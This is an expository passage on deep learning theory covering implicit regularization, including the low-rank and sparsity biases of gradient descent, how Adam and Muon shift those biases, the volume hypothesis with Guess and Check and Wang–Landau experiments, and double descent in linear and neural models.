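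The conjecture is false. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a 4 × 4 problem with six known entries. One exact fit has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, while another has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient descent starting from infinitesimally small weights goes to the rank-1 fit.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) uses a 2 × 2 matrix to rule out norms other than the nuclear norm as an explanation of what gradient descent favours. The top row is (*a*, 1) and the bottom row is (1, 0). The entry *a* is missing, so any value of it gives an exact fit.

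| Missing entry *a* | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Minimizing the nuclear norm would give *a* = 0, and minimizing any other norm would also keep *a* within a finite range. Effective rank falls toward 1 as *a* grows, so minimizing it would push *a* to infinity.

Gradient descent pushes *a* to infinity in about half of all runs. The determinant of the matrix is the top-left entry times the bottom-right, minus the product of the other two entries, which makes it −1 for every exact fit. During training, however, the determinant can't change sign. To do so it would have to pass through zero, where one of the singular values is zero, and singular values slow down so much as they shrink that they never get there. If the initial weights give the product a positive determinant, which happens with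 probability one half, then throughout training

top-left × bottom-right > top-right × bottom-left.

As the network fits the data, the right-hand side approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0. The top-left entry must therefore grow without limit for the inequality to hold, and every norm of the matrix grows with it.

The divergence depends on the known entry being exactly zero. If we replace it with 0.01, the same argument forces *a* to be at least 100, which is finite but still far from 0.01, the value that minimizes the nuclear norm. Razin and Cohen suggest that rank describes the preference of gradient descent better than any norm, and their 2020 experiments found a similar preference in a class of nonlinear networks based on higher-dimensional arrays. A preference for low rank suits film ratings, but it is not always sensible. In the original example, it fills the missing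 entry with an enormous number even though every known entry is 0 or 1.

### The scale of the initial weights

All of these results assume small initial weights. If the initial weights are large, they hardly need to move to fit the data, and the same network enters the lazy regime, where it behaves like a linear model. In the feature-learning, or "rich", regime, the weights move far relative to their initial size and the network's internal features change substantially. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that the scale of the initial weights controls the transition between the two regimes.

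They analysed simple linear networks in which the whole transition can be worked out. The two-layer case, a diagonal linear network, gives each feature *x*ᵢ a pair of weights *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ and outputs the sum of (*u*ᵢ² − *v*ᵢ²)*x*ᵢ over all features. It can compute exactly the same functions as an ordinary linear model, but it parameterizes each weight *w*ᵢ as *u*ᵢ² − *v*ᵢ².

Suppose every weight starts at α, so that the initial output is zero, and the training set is again the single input (2, 1) with label 5. The gradient for *u*ᵢ is proportional to *u*ᵢ itself, so training multiplies *u*ᵢ by a factor instead of adding something to it, and it divides *v*ᵢ by the same factor. With infinitely small steps, the effective weight on feature *i* is

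*u*ᵢ² − *v*ᵢ² = α²(e^(*kx*ᵢ) − e^(−*kx*ᵢ)),

where the number *k* is the same for both features and grows until the prediction is correct. Solving for *k* gives the following results.

| Initial weight α | Effective weights at the end | Growth of *u*₁ during training | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.00, 1.00) | × 1.005 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (2.04, 0.92) | × 1.56 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | (2.42, 0.16) | × 15.6 | 0.16 |
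| 0.01 | (2.49, 0.02) | × 158 | 0.02 |

When α is large, *k* stays close to zero, the exponentials are almost straight lines, and the effective weights are proportional to the input. The network ends at (2, 1), the fit with the smallest Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, as an ordinary linear model does when it starts from zero. When α is small, *k* has to be large, and the exponentials magnify the difference between the features. The network then approaches (2.5, 0), which ignores the second feature. This is the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm tends to give sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the small-α limit in 2017 for any number of training examples, for the version of the network with only the *u*ᵢ² terms.

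Whether sparsity helps depends on the task. If only a few of a thousand features matter, a model with an ℓ1 preference can learn them from far fewer examples than one with an ℓ2 preference. If all of them matter a little, favouring sparsity may throw away useful information.

Realistic initial weights may lie between the two extremes. In experiments, Arora and colleagues (2019) found that reducing the initial weights of the two-matrix product strengthened its bias toward low rank. They thought this bias might eventually match that of the deeper products, but only with initial weights far smaller than practitioners use.

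As Lyu and Li recount, several groups proved in 2018 and 2019 that a sufficiently wide network with suitable initial weights behaves like a linear model. Widening a network can therefore move it into this lazy regime, unless the initial weights are scaled to prevent it. When this shift happens, the extra units change how gradient descent selects among the exact fits, as well as which exact fits are available.

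### Large steps and flat minima

The proofs so far use small or infinitely small steps. Min and colleagues point out that practitioners use far larger steps than the theory allows, and that this often speeds up training and improves generalization. They attribute the better generalization to a preference for flat minima, where the loss rises only slowly as the weights move away.

Gradient descent with a large step size can't settle in some minima. Near a minimum, the loss along any one direction is roughly a parabola with some curvature *s*, and a step of size η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − η*s*. If *s* is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands further from the bottom than it started. In neural networks, the curvature often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, which researchers call the edge of stability. The weights oscillate across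 the steep direction, and the oscillations push them toward regions of lower curvature instead of making training diverge, an effect called self-stabilization.

The smallest two-layer network multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*. If it is trained to output 1 for the input 1 with loss (*uv* − 1)²/2, every pair with *uv* = 1 is an exact fit, and the largest curvature of the loss there is *u*² + *v*². This curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below 2/0.1 = 20, so it can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

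These two networks compute the same function and so have the same test error, although one minimum is 50 times as sharp as the other. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling between one layer and the next. Flatness measured in the weights therefore can't by itself explain why one function generalizes better than another. It could still help explain this if the sharp and flat minima that training finds tend to correspond to different functions, which has to be tested by experiment.

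The normalized margin has the same problem, since rescaling the layers this way changes the total norm of the weights. Lyu and Li avoided this with another version, which divides by the product of the layers' norms instead of a power of the total norm. Their proof that the smoothed margin never falls also works for this version.

### Adam and Muon

Large networks are mostly trained with optimizers other than plain gradient descent. Adam, the most common, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the square of that gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. If the gradient changes slowly, the result is close to +1 or −1, so every weight moves by about the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient.

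For a linear classifier trained on the input (2, 1) with label +1, plain gradient descent adds multiples of (2, 1) to the weights, whereas sign updates add multiples of (1, 1). The classifier trained by gradient descent gives the new input (1, −1.5) a positive score, and the one trained by sign updates gives it a negative score. The direction (1, 1) maximizes the ℓ∞ margin, which measures the size of a weight vector by its largest absolute entry. Using many features does not increase this size as long as no single weight is large, which is close to the opposite of the ℓ1 preference for a few features.

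Muon, a newer optimizer for training language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It averages recent gradients and sets every nonzero singular value of the average to 1, so the update is equally strong in all the directions it covers. This corresponds to measuring the size of a weight matrix by its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended Lyu and Li's theorem to Adam and Muon. Adam's weights approach a stationary point of the ℓ∞ margin problem, and Muon's approach a stationary point of the spectral margin problem. The theorem requires a smooth network, which excludes ordinary ReLUs, and a learning rate that shrinks faster than *t*^(1/*L* − 1), where *t* is training time. It also assumes that the direction of the weights converges.

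Later in 2026, two papers showed how much depends on such conditions. Computing singular values exactly is slow, so in practice Muon approximates. It divides the averaged gradient by its norm plus a tiny constant, 10^(−7) by default, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values toward 1. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that in linear classification this version ends up with the same maximum-margin separator as plain gradient descent. The gradient shrinks during training until it is much smaller than the constant. Muon is then dividing by almost the constant alone, and the polynomial is almost linear for such small inputs, so the update is nearly a fixed multiple of the gradient.

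For a single training input, the 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gradient descent learns weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while exact Muon makes them equal. Practical Muon drifts back to 2 to 1. Removing the constant does not restore the spectral preference, because a fixed number of polynomial steps brings the singular values only roughly to 1. With the default five steps, the weights end up in a ratio of about 0.6 to 1. Wu and colleagues recovered the preference by letting the number of polynomial steps grow with the logarithm of training time.

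The theorem has little bearing on most actual training runs. It describes the stage after gradients have fallen well below 10^(−7). For the logistic loss with inputs of norm 1 and the default settings, which include momentum, the proof also requires a step size of roughly 10^(−21) or less, far smaller than anyone would use. During ordinary training the gradient is usually much larger than the constant, so Muon may act more like its exact version.

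For Adam, the learning rate matters in more familiar settings, since it is commonly held constant or reduced only slowly. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies learning rates proportional to *t*^α. For a three-layer network, the ℓ∞ result from their earlier paper holds when α is below −2/3. Between −2/3 and −1/6, the proof needs an extra assumption about the gradients. Above −1/6, which includes a constant learning rate, there is no fixed measure of size whose margin Adam maximizes in deep linear networks. In networks with one unit per layer, trained on the same two examples, they could steer the final direction continuously by changing only the initial weights.

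This happens because old gradients stay in Adam's running averages for some time. With a high learning rate, the loss and the gradients shrink exponentially, so fast that old gradients still dominate the average of squared gradients. The ratios between the numbers Adam divides by therefore stay at values set earlier in the run. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with a separate fixed step size for each weight, and it approaches a stationary point of a weighted ℓ2 margin problem whose weighting differs from run to run.

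Batch size can also affect which classifier the optimizer finds. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, studied linear classifiers trained with a family of optimizers that includes exact Muon and sign updates. With momentum (averaging over recent gradients), small batches still give approximately the same margin as training on the full data set. Without momentum and with one example per batch, the optimizer can converge to a fundamentally different classifier.

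These differences can affect test accuracy. *From Geometry to Generalization* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) analyses linear classifiers for many classes, where each class's examples scatter evenly around a random centre. The best weights for a class point toward its centre. An optimizer that gives every class's weights an update of the same Euclidean length finds these directions almost exactly when there are many features. Adam keeps only the signs of each centre's coordinates, so its weights are about 37 degrees off on average. Exact Muon distorts the directions differently. Both fit the training data but classify new examples less accurately than the equal-length optimizer does.

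The ranking depends on the data, however. Kim and colleagues also constructed data that vary much more along some coordinate axes than others, and there Adam can do better than the equal-length method. Applying one random rotation to the whole problem reverses the result again, even though rotation preserves the distances and angles between examples. Adam favours weight vectors that are small by a measure tied to the coordinate axes, and the rotation moves the data relative to those axes.

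The claim that training favours "simple" functions is incomplete without a measure of simplicity, and the right measure depends on the optimizer, the parameterization and the initial weights. Sparse weights, evenly spread weights and low-rank matrices are all simple in some sense, but a network that is simple in one sense may be complicated in another. Gradient-based training selects among exact fits, often very strongly, but this helps on new data only to the extent that the kind of simplicity it favours suits the task.

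## Whether the optimizer or the architecture does the selecting

So far we have explained good generalization by gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues proposed a rival explanation, the volume hypothesis, which holds that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill most of the volume. If so, a method that picked uniformly at random among exact fits would still usually return one that generalizes well. The architecture would then largely determine which function the network learns, because it sets how much of weight space each function occupies.

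### Why random weights favour simple functions

The prior over functions, *P*(*f*), is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function *f*. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) estimated it for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

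If all these functions were equally likely, samples of up to ten billion random networks would almost certainly contain no function twice, but some came up again and again. The *r*th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7*r*), so the most common one made up roughly 1% of the draws. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten the list of each one's 128 outputs.

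This happens because simple functions leave many weights free. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with computer programs. Suppose every program is a string of 20 bits, and the computer ignores whatever follows an end marker. A program that needs only 5 bits, marker included, leaves 15 bits free, so a random string begins with it with probability 1/32. For a program that needs 15 bits, the probability is 1/32,768. Short programs are therefore much more likely than long ones, even though every string is equally likely. In a network, a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can take any value. A huge number of weight settings can therefore produce the same function if it needs few units.

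A preference for simple functions has to be strong to matter, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity *K*, measured in bits, grows like 2^*K*. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−*K*), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If the probability falls only like 2^(−0.8*K*), functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

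Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether the strength of this preference affects generalization. They replaced the ReLUs with tanh activations because widening the spread of a tanh network's random weights weakens its preference for simple functions. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit 64 examples exactly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing on the rest. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity predicted simple target functions well, while those with a weaker preference did much worse. Even in the weaker case, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Both kinds of network failed on very complex targets.

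Changing the spread of the random initial weights also changes where training starts, which could affect the result by itself. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted how complex the learned functions should be from the prior and the training data, without the optimizer. The predictions matched the main trends in 1,000 runs of a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Mingard and colleagues do not rule out a useful bias in SGD itself, and they think its ability to learn features probably matters on large data sets.

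### From prior probability to test error

The prior matters for generalization because of a theorem about random search. Suppose the correct labels come from a function with prior probability *p*, and we draw random networks until one fits all *n* training examples. The correct function fits them, so the search should end within about 1/*p* draws. We could have made those draws before seeing the data, so in effect we are choosing from a list of 1/*p* candidates fixed in advance. The classical theory of finite sets of functions then applies, with 1/*p* in place of the number of functions that the network can express. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the network found this way has

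test error ≤ [ ln(1/*p*) + 3 ln(2/δ) ] / *n*,

where test error means the true error rate on new data, and *p* is below ½ and δ below ⅕.

If *p* = 10^(−30) and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 69 + 16 = 85, so 1,700 examples guarantee an error of at most 5%, and 17,000 guarantee at most 0.5%. If we instead count every function that a network with a million 32-bit weights might express, ln |*H*| is about 22 million, and guaranteeing an error of at most 5% requires about 440 million examples. The number of parameters affects the new bound only if it changes *p*.

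Valle Pérez and colleagues used a related bound that does not require knowing the correct function. It replaces *p* with the probability that random weights produce the right label on every training image. In 2018 they estimated this probability for networks that sorted 10,000 images into two groups, using the fact that very wide random networks behave like Gaussian processes. For a convolutional network on MNIST digits, the bound on the error was 13.4% and the measured error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%.

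These bounds imply that random weights give the correct MNIST labels with a probability of very roughly 10^(−620). If all labellings were equally likely, the probability would be about 10^(−3,010), and the bound would be no better than guessing. For CIFAR-10 the probability is about 10^(−2,900), so the network's inductive bias suits those labels far less well.

The bound applies to trained networks only if SGD picks exact fits roughly in proportion to their prior probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that two SGD variants did this fairly closely in their small network, with some scatter, but said the question needed much more work.

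### Why extra width need not hurt

Buzaglo and colleagues also calculated how likely a large network is to match a small one. Their theorem assumes that a narrow "teacher" network produces all the correct labels, and that each weight takes one of *Q* possible values, including zero.

For example, a teacher network might have 100 inputs and 5 hidden units, and a student network the same inputs and 1,000 hidden units. The student copies the teacher if 5 of its hidden units have the same incoming and outgoing weights as the teacher's, and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 500 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, and leaves the other 99,500 weights free. With *Q* = 16, random weights meet these conditions with probability 16^(−1,500), so about 83,500 examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 5%. A bound based on counting all the student's possible functions would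 require 5.6 million examples.

In this calculation, extra width increases the number of examples required. A student with 2,000 hidden units needs another 1,000 outgoing weights to be zero, and the guarantee then requires about 139,000 examples.

It is hard to say whether suitable teachers exist for real tasks. The bound would account for the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, only if some network with 5% as many channels per layer, or about 159,000 weights, labeled the images correctly. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that ordinary training might not find such a network even if it exists.

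Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) allows continuous weights but requires smooth activation functions and noiseless labels. Each new example typically removes one dimension from the set of exact fits that differ from the teacher, until almost every remaining fit computes the teacher's function. In a deep linear network, the number of examples needed is at most the teacher's parameter count plus one, however large the student is. In an ordinary fully connected network, the bound rises with the student's width. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) covers deep ReLU networks with continuous weights, even when some labels are wrong, but its bound also weakens as the student gets wider or deeper.

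These theorems can explain why a network much larger than necessary still generalizes, but not why a larger network would generalize better, since their guarantees stay the same or weaken as the student grows. Valle Pérez and colleagues likewise expected the number of parameters to have little effect on the prior once a network can express all the functions in question.

Wilson uses the same kind of bound to argue that deep learning needs no special theory. Wilson recommends a "soft" preference for simpler functions, which gives complex functions less weight but still allows them when simpler ones don't fit the data. The classical remedy for overfitting is to forbid complex functions.

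An experiment by Mingard and colleagues fits Wilson's argument well. They discarded every learned function above a chosen level of complexity, then raised the limit. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, the error of the learner with no bias toward simplicity rose steadily. The error of the network with a strong simplicity bias hardly changed, because it rarely learned the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed. But Wilson's argument would work equally well if the bias came from the optimizer.

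### Drawing weights until they fit

Chiang and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis with Guess and Check, a method that redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. The method uses no gradients, so any generalization must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. It is also extremely slow. If each label were a coin toss, a random network would fit 16 examples once in 65,536 draws and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues reported that randomly drawn networks did about as well as networks trained with SGD when their losses, adjusted for the size of the weights, were similar.

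In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and traced the similarity to how SGD's weights were initialized. With each method, they produced 2,000 versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, that exactly fit 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. When every weight started at a random value between −1 and 1, as in the original study, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random draws. With a standard initialization, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%.

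The scale of the weights doesn't affect the random draws, because rescaling a layer in these networks doesn't change the predicted classes. It matters for SGD because, with large weights, the loss and its gradients are close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. Training then practically stops, with some images still close to the decision boundary. When Peleg and Hein started SGD with the standard scaling from random networks that already fit the data, SGD improved the networks' test accuracy in almost every case.

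The random draws still did far better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the architecture contributed a lot. But they made more than four times as many errors as well-initialized SGD. The typical exact fit generalized fairly well, but SGD consistently found better ones that took up little of the volume of exact fits.

Peleg and Hein then varied the width of LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks, using at most 32 training images. With SGD, wider networks generalized better and reached larger margins. With random draws, accuracy and the share of draws that fit the training data both stayed about the same. The benefit of extra width in these experiments therefore came from the optimizer.

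Deeper networks, by contrast, were consistently less accurate when found by random draws, and either less accurate or no better when trained by SGD. Because accuracy fell even with random draws, Peleg and Hein attributed the drop to the architecture. They did not conclude that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

Chiang and colleagues reported that widening a network increases the volume of good fits, but this result depended on how they adjusted the loss for the size of the weights. Peleg and Hein made the same kind of comparison using an adjustment based on how sharply the output responds to the input, and found the opposite trend.

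### Measuring volume with larger training sets

Guess and Check can't handle hundreds of images, but physicists have methods for estimating very small volumes that don't rely on a random sample landing inside them. Ge Zhang's *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that had to classify points on a spiral. Among the exact fits, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with the network's depth.

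Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, extended this approach to four tasks. "Entropy" here means the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test performance. The high-entropy networks generally did better than networks trained by SGD and similar methods, as the volume hypothesis predicts. This advantage was larger in narrow networks, possibly because SGD itself improves with width.

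Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the results disagreed because Peleg and Hein had used so few images. They tested the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They allowed each weight only two values, +1 or −1, so that the volume of a set of networks is the number of networks in it. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights.

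They estimated these numbers with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the networks and keeps a running estimate *g* of how many of them have each combination of training and test accuracy. Each step works as follows.

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and measure the new network's accuracy.
2. Move to the new network with probability *g*(old)/*g*(new), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
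3. Multiply the estimate for the current accuracy by a factor, which starts at about 2.72.

The walk visits common accuracies more often at first, so their estimates grow and it becomes less likely to return to them. Once it visits all accuracies about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers. The algorithm then replaces the factor with its square root and continues, which makes the estimates more precise. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and sometimes swapped networks. The longest computation took 645 hours.

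The "random" columns below give the most common test accuracy among the exact fits, in per cent. The other columns give the average accuracy of networks trained with a version of the Adam optimizer adapted to binary weights, using either the full training set or a small batch at each step.

| Training images | Network | MNIST, random | MNIST, full set | MNIST, batches | Fashion, random | Fashion, full set | Fashion, batches |
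|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
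| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient-based training did better in every comparison, but its lead generally shrank as the training set grew. From 30 to 300 images, the lead of small-batch training fell in all six pairings of network and data set, for example from 27.4 to 11.7 points for the base network on MNIST. From 300 to 600 images, it fell in three pairings and rose by about a point or less in the others, which is within the variation between runs. The accuracies of exact fits also clustered more tightly around the most common value as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues concluded that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture accounts for more of the result as the amount of data increases.

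Whether the optimizer's advantage shrinks with more training images depends on how we measure it. For the base network on MNIST, the typical exact fit made 1.7 times as many errors as full-set training when both used 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. By this ratio, the advantage grew on MNIST but shrank on Fashion-MNIST. Even 600 images are only 1% of the MNIST training set, and networks with two-valued weights may not behave like ordinary ones.

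The results on width also differ slightly. Widening the network raised the accuracy of the typical exact fit by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of six cases and barely changed it in the sixth, whereas Peleg and Hein had found almost no effect. Neither result suggests that widening a network greatly increases the share of good fits.

Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a fit generalizes depends on the correct labels outside the training set, so the training set and architecture alone can't determine which regions of weight space are "good". On tasks where the correct function is simple, they attribute the large volume of good regions to the preference for simple functions.

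### Bad fits that training can reach

A network that can memorize random labels can also fit its real training data while giving wrong answers on other data. Huang and colleagues deliberately produced such networks in 2020 by poisoning their training. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2017, in which Wu and others used an "attack" data set to raise a standard network's test error from a few per cent to nearly 100%, far worse than guessing.

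Neither the architecture nor the optimizer rules out bad exact fits, since gradient-based training can reach them when the training objective steers it there. This is compatible with the volume hypothesis, which implies only that ordinary training is unlikely to end at a bad fit. In the 2017 experiment, the networks that generalized worse were in sharper minima, which led Wu and others to conjecture that bad fits occupy much less volume. Huang and colleagues proposed the same explanation.

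Fits that do equally well on test data can also differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). After memorizing new, noisy data, networks sampled for high entropy kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, fell to about 75%.

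## Double descent: why test error peaks and then falls as a model grows

In double descent, test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the model size at which an exact fit to the training data first becomes possible, and then falls again as the model grows. Implicit regularization helps explain the second fall, because a preference among exact fits can reduce test error only if there are several of them.

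### Why an exact fit is worst when it is barely possible

A linear model with as many weights as training examples usually has only one exact fit. That fit has to reproduce the noise in the labels, even if doing so requires extreme weights.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and the training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The correct labels are 1 and 1.1, but noise raises the second to 1.3. The only weights that fit both labels exactly are now (1, 3). The inputs differ only in the second feature, and only by 0.1, so fitting a label error of 0.2 requires an error of 2 in the second weight.

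Adding a third feature unrelated to the labels makes the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0.1, −1). Infinitely many weight vectors now fit the data exactly, and gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution, about (1.15, 0.06, −0.15). The third feature differs a lot between the two examples, so small weights are enough to fit the noise. The squared distance from the true weights, now (1, 1, 0), falls from 4 to 0.92.

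The extra feature also introduces error of its own. Without noise, the two-feature model would have recovered the true weights exactly, but the three-feature model would have ended at about (1.05, 0.05, −0.05), recovering almost none of the second weight.

An exact fit multiplies the noise along each singular direction of the data matrix by 1/*s*, where *s* is the singular value for that direction. In the example, the smallest singular value is 0.07 with two features and 1.41 with three, so the largest possible factor falls from about 14 to about 0.7.

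Random data behave similarly. If the inputs' entries are independent with variance 1, the singular values for *n* examples and *p* features lie roughly between |√*p* − √*n*| and √*p* + √*n*. With 100 examples, the smallest singular value is about 5 for 25 features, close to zero for 100, and about 10 for 400.

### A formula for the whole curve

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the error of the minimum-norm solution at every model size. In their simplest case, the features are "isotropic", meaning that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, here 1. Each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ², and the true weights have squared length *r*². The ratio of parameters to examples is γ = *p*/*n*. The excess risk is the average squared difference between the model's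 prediction on a new input and the noise-free label. As *p* and *n* grow with γ fixed, it approaches

σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ is below 1, and

*r*²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ is above 1.

The terms with σ² are the variance, which comes from fitting noise and goes to infinity as γ approaches 1 from either side. The term with *r*² is the bias. Above the threshold, the learned weights are a combination of the *n* training inputs, which span only *n* of the *p* dimensions. On average that span captures a fraction 1/γ of the true weights' squared length, and the model misses the rest.

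For *r*² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Parameters per example, γ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared length of learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

A model that ignores the data and always predicts zero has an excess risk of 5. Near the threshold, the fitted model has twice that excess risk. As γ grows, the fitted model's risk falls to a minimum of 3.47 at γ ≈ 1.8, then rises back toward 5.

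In this case, test error in the second descent never falls below its lowest value in the first. The last column also shows that a small norm doesn't guarantee good predictions. At γ = 10, fitting noise does almost no harm, but the model has also learned very little of the signal, so its weights are much shorter than the true ones, whose squared length is 5.

### When the second descent goes lower than the first

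With isotropic features, a larger model has no advantage to offset its bias, because the smallest model already includes every relevant feature. Hastie and colleagues also studied models that omit some relevant features. The omitted features act like additional noise, and a larger model omits fewer of them.

Suppose the missing share of the signal is (1 + γ)^(−1.5), with the same *r*² and σ² as before. The excess risk first dips to 4.93 at γ ≈ 0.1, goes to infinity at the threshold, then falls to 4.33 at γ ≈ 3.5. The second minimum is now slightly lower than the first, but the risk still rises again for larger models.

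Adding features keeps helping for longer when a few hidden factors determine both the features and the label. Each feature is then a noisy measurement of the same factors, and a model with more features can average out more of the noise. In an example with 20 hidden factors, Hastie and colleagues found that the excess risk kept falling beyond the threshold and was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. For very large models of this kind, the best ridge penalty shrinks to zero, so the minimum-norm solution needs no further regularization.

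Hidden factors seem to describe photographs better than isotropic features do, since thousands of pixels depend on a few objects and the lighting. But the calculation treats the features as fixed, so it applies to neural networks only in the lazy regime. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the double-descent curve as well understood in linear and random-feature models but more complex in deep networks.

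### Experiments with neural networks

Wilson points out that the physicist Manfred Opper described double descent about three decades ago. It attracted wide attention only after Belkin and colleagues showed in 2018 that it occurs in several kinds of model and on real data.

Their clearest example used 10,000 MNIST images and a network whose first layer had fixed random weights, so training amounted to linear regression on random features. The threshold was at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, its test error fell below the lowest error of any smaller model, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. The norm of the weights peaked at the threshold and then fell, as in the table above. In the earlier ten-point curve fitting, the norm, adjusted for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000.

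Belkin and colleagues also trained every weight in networks with one hidden layer, using 4,000 MNIST images. With ten outputs per image, the networks had to fit 40,000 numbers, and test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. To make small networks easier to train, the researchers started each one from the trained weights of the next smaller network. Without this step, the results varied more between runs, but the peak was still visible.

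In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tested larger, more modern networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, up to its usual 64 first-layer channels, and trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data. They also tested five-layer convolutional networks and Transformers, the architecture behind language models. In some runs they replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones before training.

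| Network | Task | Wrong labels added | Test error near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | none | plateau |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 5–20% | peak |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | none | peak |
| Five-layer convolutional | CIFAR-100 | none | peak |
| Transformer | German–English translation | none | peak |

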